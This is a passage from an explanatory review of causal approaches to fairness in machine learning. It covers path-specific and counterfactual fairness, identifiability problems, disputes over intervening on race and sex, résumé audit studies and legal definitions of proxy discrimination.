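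The template assumes that no hidden factor links these groups. If that is true, all three effects can be calculated from records. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, give the formulas for the population as a whole:

Direct = Σ [Pr(Ŷ = 1 | a₁, z, w) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | a₀, z, w)] × Pr(w | a₀, z) × Pr(z)

Indirect = Σ Pr(Ŷ = 1 | a₀, z, w) × [Pr(w | a₁, z) − Pr(w | a₀, z)] × Pr(z)

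Both sums run over every combination of z and w. The direct effect compares people who differ in the protected attribute but match on everything else. The indirect effect holds fixed how group a₀ is treated and changes how common each value of the mediators is. The spurious effect is the observed gap minus the total causal effect.

The size of a gap between two groups doesn't show how much of it is direct, indirect or spurious. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a university where 70% of men and 50% of women apply to the sciences, and the rest apply to the arts. The sciences admit 80% of applicants and the arts admit 10%. Men are therefore 14 points more likely to get in, entirely because of department choice. The gap was the same size in Berkeley's six largest departments. A university that added 14 points to every man's chance of admission would also have the same gap.

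*Fair Enough?* (2023) explains that, in the Berkeley case, flipping gender while keeping the department fixed measures only the direct effect. A tester who can run a classifier that takes gender as an input can therefore find the direct effect without a causal graph, but needs one for the indirect effect. If she has only records of past decisions, she needs a graph for both.

### Judging one path at a time

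A single mediator can lie on both acceptable and unacceptable causal pathways. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of the protected attribute along particular pathways, which the user chooses. Path-specific fairness requires that the decision stay the same when the attribute changes only along those pathways. Counterfactual fairness is the special case in which every pathway counts as unfair.

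*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a college that sees only each applicant's race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect the score both through how well prepared an applicant is and in ways unrelated to preparation, such as access to test coaching. The college might consider race's effect through preparation acceptable but not its effect through coaching.

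Let opportunity be E = 5 − 2A, preparation M = E + U, and the test score T = M + E. An applicant in group 1 with U = 1 has E = 3, M = 4 and T = 7. If we change her group along every path, her opportunity becomes 5, her preparation 6 and her score 11. If we change it only along the coaching path, her score is calculated with an opportunity of 5, but her preparation stays at 4, so she scores 9. If the college admits everyone who scores at least 10, it violates counterfactual fairness, because she would have been admitted as a member of group 0, but it treats her fairly by the path-specific standard, because she would have missed the cut-off even with better coaching.

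Her opportunity had to be 5 for the test and 3 for her preparation at the same time. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) calls such a variable a "recanting witness" and explains that, when there is one, records and a causal graph are not enough to identify the effect. We got an answer here only because we wrote down the equations. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) proposes substitute effects that can be computed in such cases, but they no longer add up exactly to the total effect. Another option, which Kaddour and colleagues attribute to Wu and others, is to bound the path-specific effect.

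There are two main ways to build a predictor that meets a path-specific standard. Nabi and Shpitser constrain the model during fitting, in effect looking for the distribution closest to the data among those with no unfair effects. Chiappa, in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018), instead corrects the variables that lie on unfair pathways. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) works through the linear case. If only the direct path is unfair, the corrected prediction is y + θ(a′ − a), where θ is the protected attribute's direct coefficient. If the path through the department is also unfair, the correction becomes (θ + φδ)(a′ − a), where δ is the attribute's effect on the department variable and φ is that variable's effect on the outcome. Suppose being a woman lowers a score by 1 directly and by 3 through the department. A woman who scored 10 then gets 11 if only the direct path counts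 as unfair, or 14 if both do.

So far nothing limits the effects along the paths that the tester accepts, so a predictor could exaggerate the effect of department choice and still pass. In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024), Plečko and Bareinboim prevent this by requiring the attribute's effect along an accepted path to be the same size for the prediction as for the true outcome. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023), they call the accepted paths the business necessity set, after the defence in US discrimination law that a practice is necessary to the business.

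*Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) adapts both requirements to continuous attributes such as age. Comparing every pair of ages is impractical, so the paper multiplies the slopes along each path. If each extra year of age adds 0.1 prior offences, and each prior offence adds 2 points to a risk score, the path through prior offences contributes 0.2 points per year of age. That product must be zero on a forbidden path. On an accepted path, the slope of each arrow must match its slope in the process that generated the data.

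### Resolving variables

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, acknowledge that judging every path is tedious and propose judging variables instead. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory, such as department choice at Berkeley, if we accept that route. A predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination if some directed path from the attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable.

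This is simpler but less precise. If the college above declares the test score a resolving variable, it approves the effect of coaching along with the effect of preparation. If there are no resolving variables, the attribute must not affect the prediction at all, a causal criterion that resembles the group criterion of demographic parity. If the true label is the only resolving variable, the attribute may affect the prediction only through the label, which resembles equalized odds.

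Kilbertus and colleagues then prove that no observational criterion can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination, even if we know the joint distribution of the protected attribute, the true label and the features, and have already agreed which features are resolving. The same holds for the most accurate predictor that satisfies equalized odds.

For their proof, Kilbertus and colleagues reuse two scenarios from Hardt and colleagues that have the same joint distribution, and mark the same feature as resolving in both. Every path from the attribute to the most accurate predictor passes through that feature in one scenario, but some paths avoid it in the other. A test that uses only the joint distribution gives the same answer in both scenarios, so it must be wrong in one of them.

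Unresolved discrimination can still be detected from data under some conditions. The two graphs imply different patterns of independence, so they can produce the same distribution only if some effects cancel exactly. Researchers who infer graphs from data usually assume faithfulness, which rules out such cancellations. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that violations of this assumption arise naturally when people design predictors. This seems right, since designers who enforce a fairness constraint often make effects cancel on purpose. Kilbertus and colleagues also define proxy discrimination, a counterpart to unresolved discrimination in which only paths through a named proxy are objectionable.

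### What happens when a decision rule must satisfy these definitions

Nilforoshan and colleagues asked what decisions a college would make if it adopted causal fairness as a rule. They simulated 100,000 applicants, in which one racial group had fewer educational opportunities on average. The college had limited places and valued both graduates and diversity. For each fairness definition, they computed the best admissions policy that satisfied it. In every case, some other policy produced more graduates and a more diverse class. Under counterfactual fairness, and under path-specific fairness that treated the coaching path as unfair, the best policy was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance.

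Suppose, for example, that a college admits every high scorer and no low scorer. A high scorer in group 1 would have had a 90% chance of a high score and a 10% chance of a low one if she had been in group 0. Her chance of admission would then fall from 100% to 90%, which violates the definition. To keep it at 100%, the college must also admit every low scorer in group 0. If those low scorers might have had any score as members of group 1, the college must admit everyone in group 1 too. It doesn't have enough places, so it has to give everyone the same lower chance of admission.

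The argument holds whenever changing someone's group could lead from any score to any other. If the college also knows applicants' ages and race does not affect age, it may use age, so it would end up admitting people by age alone. The argument fails if changing group shifts every score by the same constant. In the earlier example with X = 2A + U, a college could set its cut-off 2 points higher for group 1 and be counterfactually fair without a lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such regular effects to be rare. Some versions of path-specific fairness, including Nabi and Shpitser's, compare averages over broader groups of people and therefore do not require a lottery either. The more general theorem still applies to them, so for almost every distribution of applicants, a policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is worse than some alternative for everyone who values both graduates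 and diversity to some degree.

*Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) starts from the similar problem that, under weak conditions, a counterfactually fair policy must ignore the protected attribute and everything it affects. The paper proposes imposing fairness on the utility function that the policy maximises instead of on the policy itself. Adopting this remedy means accepting most of the criticism. A defender of causal fairness could instead say that fairness limits how a college may treat each applicant, whatever the effect on its graduates. This position is coherent but hard to defend when the rule also admits fewer people from the disadvantaged group.

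The criticism also applies to non-causal definitions, since Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds. It is aimed at people who design decision rules, and has less force against someone who only wants to measure an effect. Still, it means a tester who finds a non-zero effect shouldn't assume that forcing it to zero is the best remedy. The efficient policies in the simulation use a different cut-off for each racial group, so they would fail a test for a direct effect of race.

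### Mediator or confounder?

Plečko and Bareinboim list postcode as an example of a confounder. In the loan example, however, it would be a mediator, because segregated housing made postcode an effect of group membership. Reclassifying it from mediator to confounder turns an indirect effect into a spurious one, and a tester who objects only to causal effects would change her verdict.

Berarducci and colleagues' analysis of the effect of sex on income in a revised version of the Adult dataset shows how much the estimated direct effect can depend on the choice of confounders and mediators. With education as the confounder and working hours as the mediator, women were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and the direct effect accounted for about 16 of those points. With relationship status and native country as confounders, and working hours and occupation as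 mediators, the gap was 17 points, the direct effect was −0.5 points, and nearly all of the gap was spurious.

Neither version is convincing, because the first assumes that sex doesn't affect education and the second assumes that it doesn't affect relationship status. The relationship column records whether a person is a husband or a wife, so it partly encodes sex. Berarducci and colleagues read the second result as showing no substantial discrimination, but a better reading is that holding "husband" or "wife" fixed removes most of the difference they were trying to explain.

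Inferring the graph from data with software does not remove the problem. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of gender on death among 299 heart failure patients. The researchers compared a graph drawn with a medical expert's help to graphs from four discovery algorithms, and calculated effects for the expert's graph and the graph from one algorithm, FCI. The direct effect was −6.88 percentage points under the expert's graph and +3.17 under FCI's. The indirect effect also changed sign, from −4.48 to +5.03.

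The change of sign is weaker evidence than it looks. Nagesh and colleagues say that neither direct effect is distinguishable from zero, and the standard deviations of the direct and indirect effects exceeded 39 points under the expert's graph. The change in the variables' roles is more informative. Every covariate except ejection fraction (a measure of how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat) moved from mediator to confounder, and FCI found only 7 of the 27 links in the expert's graph. The expert's graph isn't a reliable standard either, since it relies on one expert and contains loops, which causal graphs of this kind don't allow.

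### Hidden common causes

Even with a correct list of mediators, the estimated direct effect can be wrong if the records leave out a common cause. Suppose the harder department admits 60% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones, whatever their gender. Half of the women who apply are strong, but men apply only if they are strong. The department then admits 60% of the men and 40% of the women. If the records don't show who is strong, the formula for the direct effect gives −20 points, even though the department treats men and women identically.

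One response is to estimate how strong the hidden factor would have to be to change the conclusion. Valério and colleagues describe a 2019 method of this kind by Kilbertus and others. It keeps the graph fixed, varies the assumed correlation between hidden causes, and bounds the resulting unfairness.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* reports an interval of effects calculated from many possible causal models. The method uses FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, to find graphs that fit the data, and discards those that contradict background knowledge. It then draws thousands of complete causal models consistent with the records, calculates the effect in each, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of these effects. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the intervals contained the true effects.

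The method gave the following intervals for COMPAS, in percentage points. The outcome is a risk score above 5, and the gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of that outcome. Direct effects are for a change from the first-named group to the second, while indirect effects, spurious effects and gaps are for the opposite change.

| Attribute | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Observed gap |
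|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (African-American, all others) | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
| Age (over 30, under 30) | 3.3 to 45.1 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
| Sex (male, female) | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

The data support the claim that being under 30 directly raises a person's chance of a high score, but the increase could be anywhere from 3 to 45 points. The spurious effect of age could be positive or negative. These intervals are wide because hidden causes could affect the data in many different ways, and collecting more records of the same kind might not narrow them.

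In every model drawn, the direct and indirect effects of race are zero by assumption rather than by precise measurement, because the graph the team settled on has no directed path from race to the score. Under the same graph, COMPAS is also counterfactually fair with respect to race. The team still argues that the spurious effect of about 25 points should count as unfair, because the outcome is an algorithm's output and nobody has a full list of the variables behind it.

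### Averaging over possible graphs

Valério and colleagues account for uncertainty about the graph by resampling the training data many times, running a discovery algorithm on each sample, and collecting every graph that fits. They then compute each person's counterfactual under every graph and report the mean and spread of the changes in the classifier's predictions. Their main measure is the flip rate among people whose original prediction was negative, meaning the share whose prediction becomes positive when the protected attribute changes.

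They first tried this on 1,000 simulated people with a protected attribute A and two features, X₁ and X₂. The table gives the results for a logistic regression classifier.

| What the tester assumes | Mean share that switch | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.5% | 0 to 60.0% |
| Neither feature causes A | 57.9% | 50.0 to 66.7% |
| A does not cause X₁ | 0.4% | 0 to 6.7% |

Every row uses the same data and classifier. Without assumptions about the causal graph, the tester learns almost nothing. The other two assumptions each give a narrow interval, but the two intervals contradict each other. A narrow interval therefore shows only that the graphs the tester kept give similar results, possibly because the tester excluded the graphs that would give different ones.

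On COMPAS data, they trained three classifiers to predict reoffending without using race, and assumed that nothing else in the data causes race, age or sex. Depending on the classifier, 27% to 42% of the white defendants predicted not to reoffend would have been predicted to reoffend had they been Black. The widest of the three intervals for these estimates ran only from 24.5% to 29.1%.

So one analysis of the COMPAS data finds no causal effect of race on the score, and another finds that race changes many predictions. One tests the COMPAS score and the other tests new classifiers, but this probably isn't the main reason they disagree. Both assume that criminal record doesn't affect race. Valério and colleagues also assume that there are no hidden common causes, so any association between race and criminal record must be an effect of race. The bounding method allows hidden common causes,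 and in its graph they account for the association between race and the score. Its example of such a cause is the defendant's postcode. If segregation makes postcode an effect of race, as in the loan example, the 25 points classed as spurious would be an indirect effect.

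## Whether race or sex can be intervened on at all

Both analyses of the COMPAS data compare defendants with hypothetical versions of themselves of a different race. Courts sometimes make the same comparison. Phenomenal World (2019) describes how Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the do(P = p) notation, supports his account of discrimination with Carson v. Bethlehem Steel. The court in that case asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. Many statisticians, philosophers and sociologists doubt that this question has a definite answer, but their reasons differ, and a reply to one may not address the others.

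### Three objections

The oldest objection is that nobody can change a person's race. Statisticians who follow Donald Rubin and Paul Holland define a causal effect as the difference between what happens to someone who receives a treatment and what would have happened to the same person without it. A patient is the same person with or without a drug, but Holland argued that someone whose attribute changed, such as their race, would no longer be the same unit. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, quotes Holland's slogan, "No causation without manipulation."

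Another objection is that people acquire a race at birth, so nearly everything else about them comes later and may be an effect of it. Kohler-Hausmann argues that we can't imagine the comedian Eddie Murphy becoming white at 23 and otherwise staying the same, because he developed his speech, education and humour while living as a Black man. She compares this to asking how many people would have ridden the Washington metro if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated in January 2017. Her inauguration would have required many earlier events to be different too.

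Counterfactual fairness partly avoids this problem, because it lets the effects of race change along with race. But the tester then needs equations for how race affects a person's whole life, and the result may not answer her question. Much as Fawkes and colleagues did for law school applicants, Weinberger (2023) points out in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that a rejected job candidate probably wouldn't have applied if she had lived her whole life as a member of another race. That counterfactual is little help in deciding whether the employer discriminated against her.

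The deepest objection is that race and sex are partly made up of the things that causal graphs show as their effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, call such relations constitutive. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule rather than cause it. If we remove one hydrogen atom, we get a different substance, not a water molecule with one property changed.

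Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that Sunday Mass and belief in papal infallibility are part of what "Catholic" means. If all Catholics gave up Mass for Saturday services at a synagogue, the word would no longer mean what it does now. A graph with arrows from "Catholic" to Mass and to belief therefore misdescribes the relation, even though many Catholics skip Mass and it looks possible to estimate the direct effect of being Catholic with Mass and belief held fixed. In the same way, they argue, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society, so an arrow from sex to choice of department is also a mistake.

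They challenge modularity, the assumption that we can change one equation in a structural causal model without changing the others. We relied on it in the earlier example with two departments. To separate the direct effect from the indirect one, we assumed that the departments would still admit 50% and 20% of men if men started choosing departments the way women do. If a department's attitude to men depends partly on how many men apply, that assumption is false.

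Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also argue that the direct effect loses its moral importance once we remove the other effects. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it isn't discrimination in the sense that worries us, because attached earlobes affect nothing else in people's lives. It would become discrimination if society also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics.

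The earlobe example explains why sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong, but it doesn't show that the direct effect is impossible to measure. We could find out how often the officer rejects people for their earlobes without knowing whether to call it discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also accept that an experimenter can change one person's features without changing the social category. This matters for classifiers because a trained classifier applies the same formula after a tester edits an application, so modularity holds for its inputs. Modularity is much less certain to hold for the equations that describe what else in the application would have been different.

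### Questions a tester should answer first

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, conclude that counterfactuals about race and sex can create more problems in fairness research than they solve. They list ten matters that researchers who still use such counterfactuals should settle and make public. Their example is Nora, a Latina applicant whom a college rejected.

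| Matter | What the tester should answer |
|---|---|
| Perspective | What is race? |
| Choice | Why adopt this view of race and not another? |
| Knowledge | Whom did she consult about it? |
| Method | Will she compare possible worlds or use a causal model, and why? |
| Reliability | Would the other method give the same answer about Nora? |
| Similarity | What does she give up by choosing one set of similar worlds over another? |
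| Comparison | What justifies keeping almost everything about Nora fixed except her race? |
| Idealization | What does a variable for race leave out? |
| Context | Does the way race works in society conflict with changing it in this way? |
| Harm | Could this view of race get in the way of fighting racial injustice? |

The philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker analyze counterfactuals by comparing possible worlds. On their account, "if Nora had not been Latina, the college would have admitted her" is true if it admits her in the worlds most like ours in which she isn't Latina. But it is unclear which worlds those are. Nora might have the same grades and address, or her family might have lived elsewhere and sent her to a better school. If the college admits her only in the second case, the truth of the statement depends on which world we consider closer, and a causal model makes that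 choice explicit but doesn't justify it.

Kasirzadeh and Smart go further and argue that counterfactual fairness probably requires an outdated view of race as a biological trait. They reach this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. Sceptics deny that races exist at all, and constructivists, who see race as a product of history and power, cannot separate it from the fight against injustice. This isn't convincing. In Weinberger's example, an authentic painting is worth more than a near-perfect forgery only because of how our society values art, yet we can still ask whether a painting sold for a high price because it was authentic. Kasirzadeh and Smart also describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything about a person the same except race, but the definition of Kusner and colleagues lets the effects of race change too.

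The ten questions are still a useful checklist, especially the one about comparison, which many published tests don't answer. But answering them only requires the tester to state her assumptions, so she could answer all ten and still have chosen a bad counterfactual.

### Can a hypothetical intervention do without a procedure?

According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, Pearl replies to the first objection that a researcher can write down an intervention and work out its consequences without any physical means of carrying it out. This seems right. No ethics board would let researchers force people to smoke, but, as Weinberger says, it is clear enough what the experiment would be. Kohler-Hausmann agrees that practical limits are not the real problem.

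Intervening on race is ambiguous because it could mean too many different changes. Weinberger mentions changing a person's appearance, changing how others see her, and changing whether she lives in a society with racial disparities. These would have different effects, and do(A = 1) doesn't specify which one the tester means. Even if we accept Pearl's reply that the tester needn't say how she would make the change, she still has to say what it is.

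The same problem arises for sex. Weinberger discusses a case from Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman in which an employer fires a man for being married to a man. If he had been a woman married to a man, he would have kept his job, so it looks like sex discrimination. If he had been a woman married to a woman, the employer would still have fired him, so it looks like discrimination by sexual orientation only. The first comparison keeps his spouse's sex fixed and the second keeps his orientation fixed. We can't choose between them by requiring everything else to stay the same, because changing his sex means changing one or the other.

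Pearl's reply doesn't answer the constitutive objection either, since writing an equation for race doesn't show that race is separate from its supposed effects. *Causal Agnosticism About Race* argues that we can reasonably withhold judgement on whether race is a cause, because race often violates the conditions we need for inferring that something is one. That position is defensible in general, but someone who has to test a lender's classifier needs a narrower question that she can answer.

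### Changing income instead of race

Epidemiologists often regress a health outcome on race and income, and then have to interpret the coefficient for race. In *Rejoinder*, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) explain that they aimed to interpret it causally without imagining a change in anyone's race. On their interpretation, the coefficient is the gap in the health outcome that would remain between two racial groups if both had the same distribution of socioeconomic status.

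Suppose 70% of white people and 40% of Black people have high incomes. Among white people, 10% of high earners and 20% of low earners are in poor health. Among Black people, the figures are 15% and 25%. Overall, 13% of white people and 21% of Black people are in poor health, a gap of 8 points. A regression that adjusts for income gives a coefficient of 5 points for race. If Black people had the same incomes as white people, 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 25 = 18% of them would be in poor health, which is 5 points above the white rate. So closing the income gap would remove 3 of the 8 points.

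VanderWeele and Robinson add that the meaning of the coefficient depends on whether the researcher adjusts for socioeconomic status early or later in life. If she adjusts only for childhood income, the remaining gap includes inequality that arises through adult income.

Kohler-Hausmann objects that this calculation assumes too much stability, because being Black might affect health differently in a society that had closed the income gap, and the rates of 15% and 25% might no longer apply. This is a serious problem for predictions about health, but less so for a classifier, which uses the same formula until somebody retrains it. A tester could therefore ask how much of a gap in loan refusals would remain if the groups had equal incomes, although she would have to decide whether to change savings and addresses too. The remaining gap would reflect every other difference between the groups that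 affects the classifier, so she couldn't assume that it was all discrimination.

### Race as a bundle of elements

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, accept that race is a social construct and see this as the solution to the problem of how to intervene on it. They treat race as a collection of elements, such as name, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which a researcher can change. They propose two kinds of study. In the first, researchers expose decision-makers to a racial cue and measure how they respond. In the second, researchers compare people within one racial group who differ in some element that can change, such as where they live.

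This gives the tester something definite to change, and it suits classifiers, whose inputs are often elements of this kind. But the elements may not have separate effects. Suppose a classifier refuses applicants who have both a distinctively Black name and an address in South, and approves everyone else. Changing either the name or the address would get an applicant with both approved, but an applicant with only one of them is already approved, so changing it makes no difference. The tester therefore can't report a single effect for either element, and adding the two effects for an applicant with both would count the same refusal twice.

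Kohler-Hausmann objects that the bundle metaphor suggests that race as a whole would keep its causal properties when a researcher changes one of its elements. If race has its meaning and effects because of those elements and how they fit together, changing one may change what race is and does. *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality* (2014), a commentary on Sen and Wasow's approach from before their article appeared, endorses the approach but suggests that such experiments may change the conditions in which people encounter race, not race itself.

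Weinberger's criticism is more practical. Sen and Wasow don't say how the sticks relate to the bundle, so they can't explain why a tester should replace a name with one particular name rather than another. If a name were part of race, any change to it might seem as good as any other. Testers choose names because the names give information about race, which makes a name a proxy for race and not a part of it.

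### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, define the treatment as the applicant's race as perceived by the decision-maker, instead of the race itself. This answers the objection about manipulation, because experimenters can change perceptions. It also answers the objection about timing, because a perception begins at a particular moment and can't affect anything that happened earlier.

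Eddie Murphy did something like this in a 1984 television sketch. He put on white makeup and went around New York, where a shop gave him a free newspaper and a bank lent him $50,000 without collateral or identification. The sketch is fiction, but it shows why we only need to know how people would treat Murphy now if they thought he was white, not how he would have turned out if he had been born white.

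The moment of perception also determines what a tester may control for. Kohler-Hausmann describes a case in Alamance County, North Carolina, in which the government's expert analysed 20,059 forms to see whether sheriff's deputies treated Latino drivers differently after stopping them. The judge objected that the expert hadn't controlled for things such as how drivers reacted to the deputies. On Greiner and Rubin's approach, controlling for a driver's reaction would be a mistake, because it may result from how the deputy treated him.

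The approach needs an identifiable decision-maker. Greiner (2006), in *Causation and Manipulation, V*, gives the effect of a candidate's race on an election as an example where there is no such decision-maker. Kohler-Hausmann adds the case of deciding where to send police patrols, which has no earlier moment to use as a baseline because the planners already know the racial composition of each neighbourhood.

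It also assumes that "Black" and "white" mean the same thing to every decision-maker, that it makes no difference how they came to perceive an applicant's race, and that one decision doesn't affect another. Some of this is easier with a classifier, because the tester can run the same program on every application, and if it doesn't learn between runs, the results don't affect each other. But a classifier usually receives all its inputs at once, so it doesn't receive information about race at a separate moment, and the tester has to decide which inputs count as racial information and which count as qualifications.

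Kusner and colleagues also suggested perceived race as something a researcher could intervene on. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people don't agree about what race is, so we don't know what someone perceives when they perceive race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) develop this into a dilemma in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*. A prosecutor who reads that a suspect is Black may also form beliefs about his income or criminal record. A study needs to control for those beliefs if they are separate from perceiving his race, but if they are part of it, controlling for them leaves out part of the effect the study set out to measure.

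Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find it implausible that people perceive race without forming any such beliefs. They suspect that researchers often control for income because they consider it a fair basis for a decision, and then present the result as the effect of race. They conclude that researchers should defend their assumptions about what race is and which treatment is fair, not that tests of discrimination are impossible. This demand is reasonable, and a tester can meet it by reporting results with and without the disputed information.

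### Résumés with swapped names

Sen and Wasow recommend much the same experiment as Greiner and Rubin. The tester changes a signal of race, such as a name, without changing the person. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan ran the best-known study of this kind in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They sent almost 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers who had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago, and gave each résumé a distinctively white or Black name. Employers called back about 9.7% of the applicants with white names and 6.5% of those with Black names. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications can't explain the gap.

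Weinberger describes how Bertrand and Mullainathan took candidate names from birth certificates and then surveyed people to see which race they associated with each one. The researchers dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African-American names, because respondents didn't perceive them that way.

An employer may infer an applicant's social class as well as their race from their name. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (2017), S. Michael Gaddis found that people were less likely to recognise a name as Black if it was more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers. Researchers who choose the most recognisable Black names may therefore select names associated with less educated families.

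Employers who don't care about race could still produce a large racial gap in callbacks if they respond to the class a name suggests. Suppose they call back 10% of applicants whose names sound middle-class and 6% of everyone else. If 90% of the white names and 10% of the Black names in an audit sound middle-class, the callback rates will be 9.6% and 6.4%, almost exactly what Bertrand and Mullainathan found. They looked for evidence that class explained their result and found little, so this probably isn't what happened, but we can't rule it out from the callback rates alone.

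A tester can use names from different social classes within each race and compare names of similar class across races. Gaddis's finding suggests, however, that some of the added Black names will be weaker signals of race. The tester must also decide whether to remove the class signal at all. If employers reject Lakisha because they assume that a Black applicant is poor, many people would call that racial discrimination, and matching the names by class could hide it.

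Kohler-Hausmann accepts that audits can provide evidence of discrimination, but denies that they isolate the effect of race. Identical qualifications don't always convey the same information. For example, an employer who knows that a city's schools are segregated may interpret the same high school diploma differently on a Black applicant's résumé. Similarly, a man and a woman who wear the same skirt to an interview differ in more than their sex. In her view, audits persuade us because we already believe that employers should treat the applicants being compared alike.

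Weinberger defends the causal reading. In what he calls signal manipulation, the experimenter sets a signal of race, such as a name, to the value it would have had if the person's race had been different. This imitates the relationship between names and race outside the experiment without changing anyone's race. He argues that this is compatible with race being a social construct, just as a dealer could test the value of authenticity by listing a genuine painting as a forgery.

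Weinberger and Kohler-Hausmann disagree less than it seems. Both accept that Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment can reveal discrimination, and both think that choosing a signal of race takes social knowledge as well as statistics. Weinberger is more convincing on whether a counterfactual test can detect unequal treatment, since it is hard to see how else an applicant could show that her race made a difference. But Kohler-Hausmann is right that the test alone can't establish why the treatment is wrong, or which differences between applicants an employer may consider.

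Bertrand and Mullainathan's survey checked what people infer from a name, but a résumé-screening classifier may have learned different associations. If its training data contained few people called Lakisha, changing the name to Emily may have no effect, even if the classifier depends heavily on race through postcodes or the names of colleges. Weinberger notes that measuring the whole influence along a path requires changing enough signals to account for all of it. The tester therefore has to find out which inputs or internal representations carry information about the protected attribute before replacing a named proxy or editing a visible feature in a photograph.

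## Testing whether a classifier depends on a named proxy

A tester who can't change someone's race can instead change a proxy for it, such as a name or postcode. She first has to decide which features count as proxies, and published definitions differ. She then has to decide whether the rest of the application should stay fixed or change with the proxy.

### Choosing the proxy

Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy as any descendant of the protected attribute in the causal graph that we choose to label as one. They have in mind observable features that correlate with the attribute but in our view shouldn't affect the prediction, such as a name or the language someone speaks at home. The label is a moral judgement, as it was for resolving variables, but every path that avoids a proxy is now acceptable by default. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*,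 calls this the benevolent viewpoint and contrasts it with the skeptic viewpoint behind resolving variables. The benevolent default suits a tester checking one specific complaint, but a harmful feature that nobody thought to label will pass the test.

A proxy does not have to be an effect of the thing it stands for. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives the example of an employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs and so prefers applicants who are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health causes both this willingness and low healthcare costs, and neither causes the other.

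Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, define a proxy without reference to causes. The proxy must strongly predict the protected attribute, and the attribute must strongly predict the proxy. Tschantz illustrates this with a gym that has separate locker rooms for men and women. Someone's locker number reveals their sex, but their sex doesn't reveal the number, since each room has many lockers. By this definition, the room is a proxy for sex and the locker number isn't.

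With the two-way requirement, if only the last digit of a postcode is informative about race, the definition picks out that digit and not the whole postcode. A one-way definition would also flag almost every large model, because the model's inputs, taken together, nearly always predict the protected attribute.

Datta and colleagues measure the association with

d(P, A) = 1 − [H(P | A) + H(A | P)] / H(P, A).

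H(P | A) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the proxy once we know the attribute. H(A | P) is the uncertainty that remains about the attribute once we know the proxy, and H(P, A) is the uncertainty about both together. The measure is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. In the loan example, 80% of group 0 live in North and 80% of group 1 live in South. H(P | A) and H(A | P) are each 0.72 bits and H(P, A) is 1.72 bits, so the association is only 0.16. Values that look small on this scale can describe quite strong segregation.

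In the European Union and the United Kingdom, whether it is lawful to use a proxy can depend on how closely the proxy is linked to the protected characteristic. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) explains that an employer or lender may justify indirect discrimination as a proportionate way of reaching a reasonable aim, but can hardly ever justify direct discrimination. Using a proxy is direct discrimination if the proxy is "inextricably linked" to the protected characteristic, as pregnancy is to sex.

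British judges look for an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the rule disadvantages has the protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men between 60 and 64 lost out because of the difference, so the rule discriminated directly. The Court of Justice of the European Union has been more generous to claimants, holding that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief can discriminate directly on grounds of religion, even though some people wear them for political reasons.

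Weerts and colleagues conclude that the courts in effect require a deterministic link, meaning that the proxy would not apply to a person if she did not have the protected characteristic. They admit that no court has stated this explicitly and that the case law is sometimes inconsistent.

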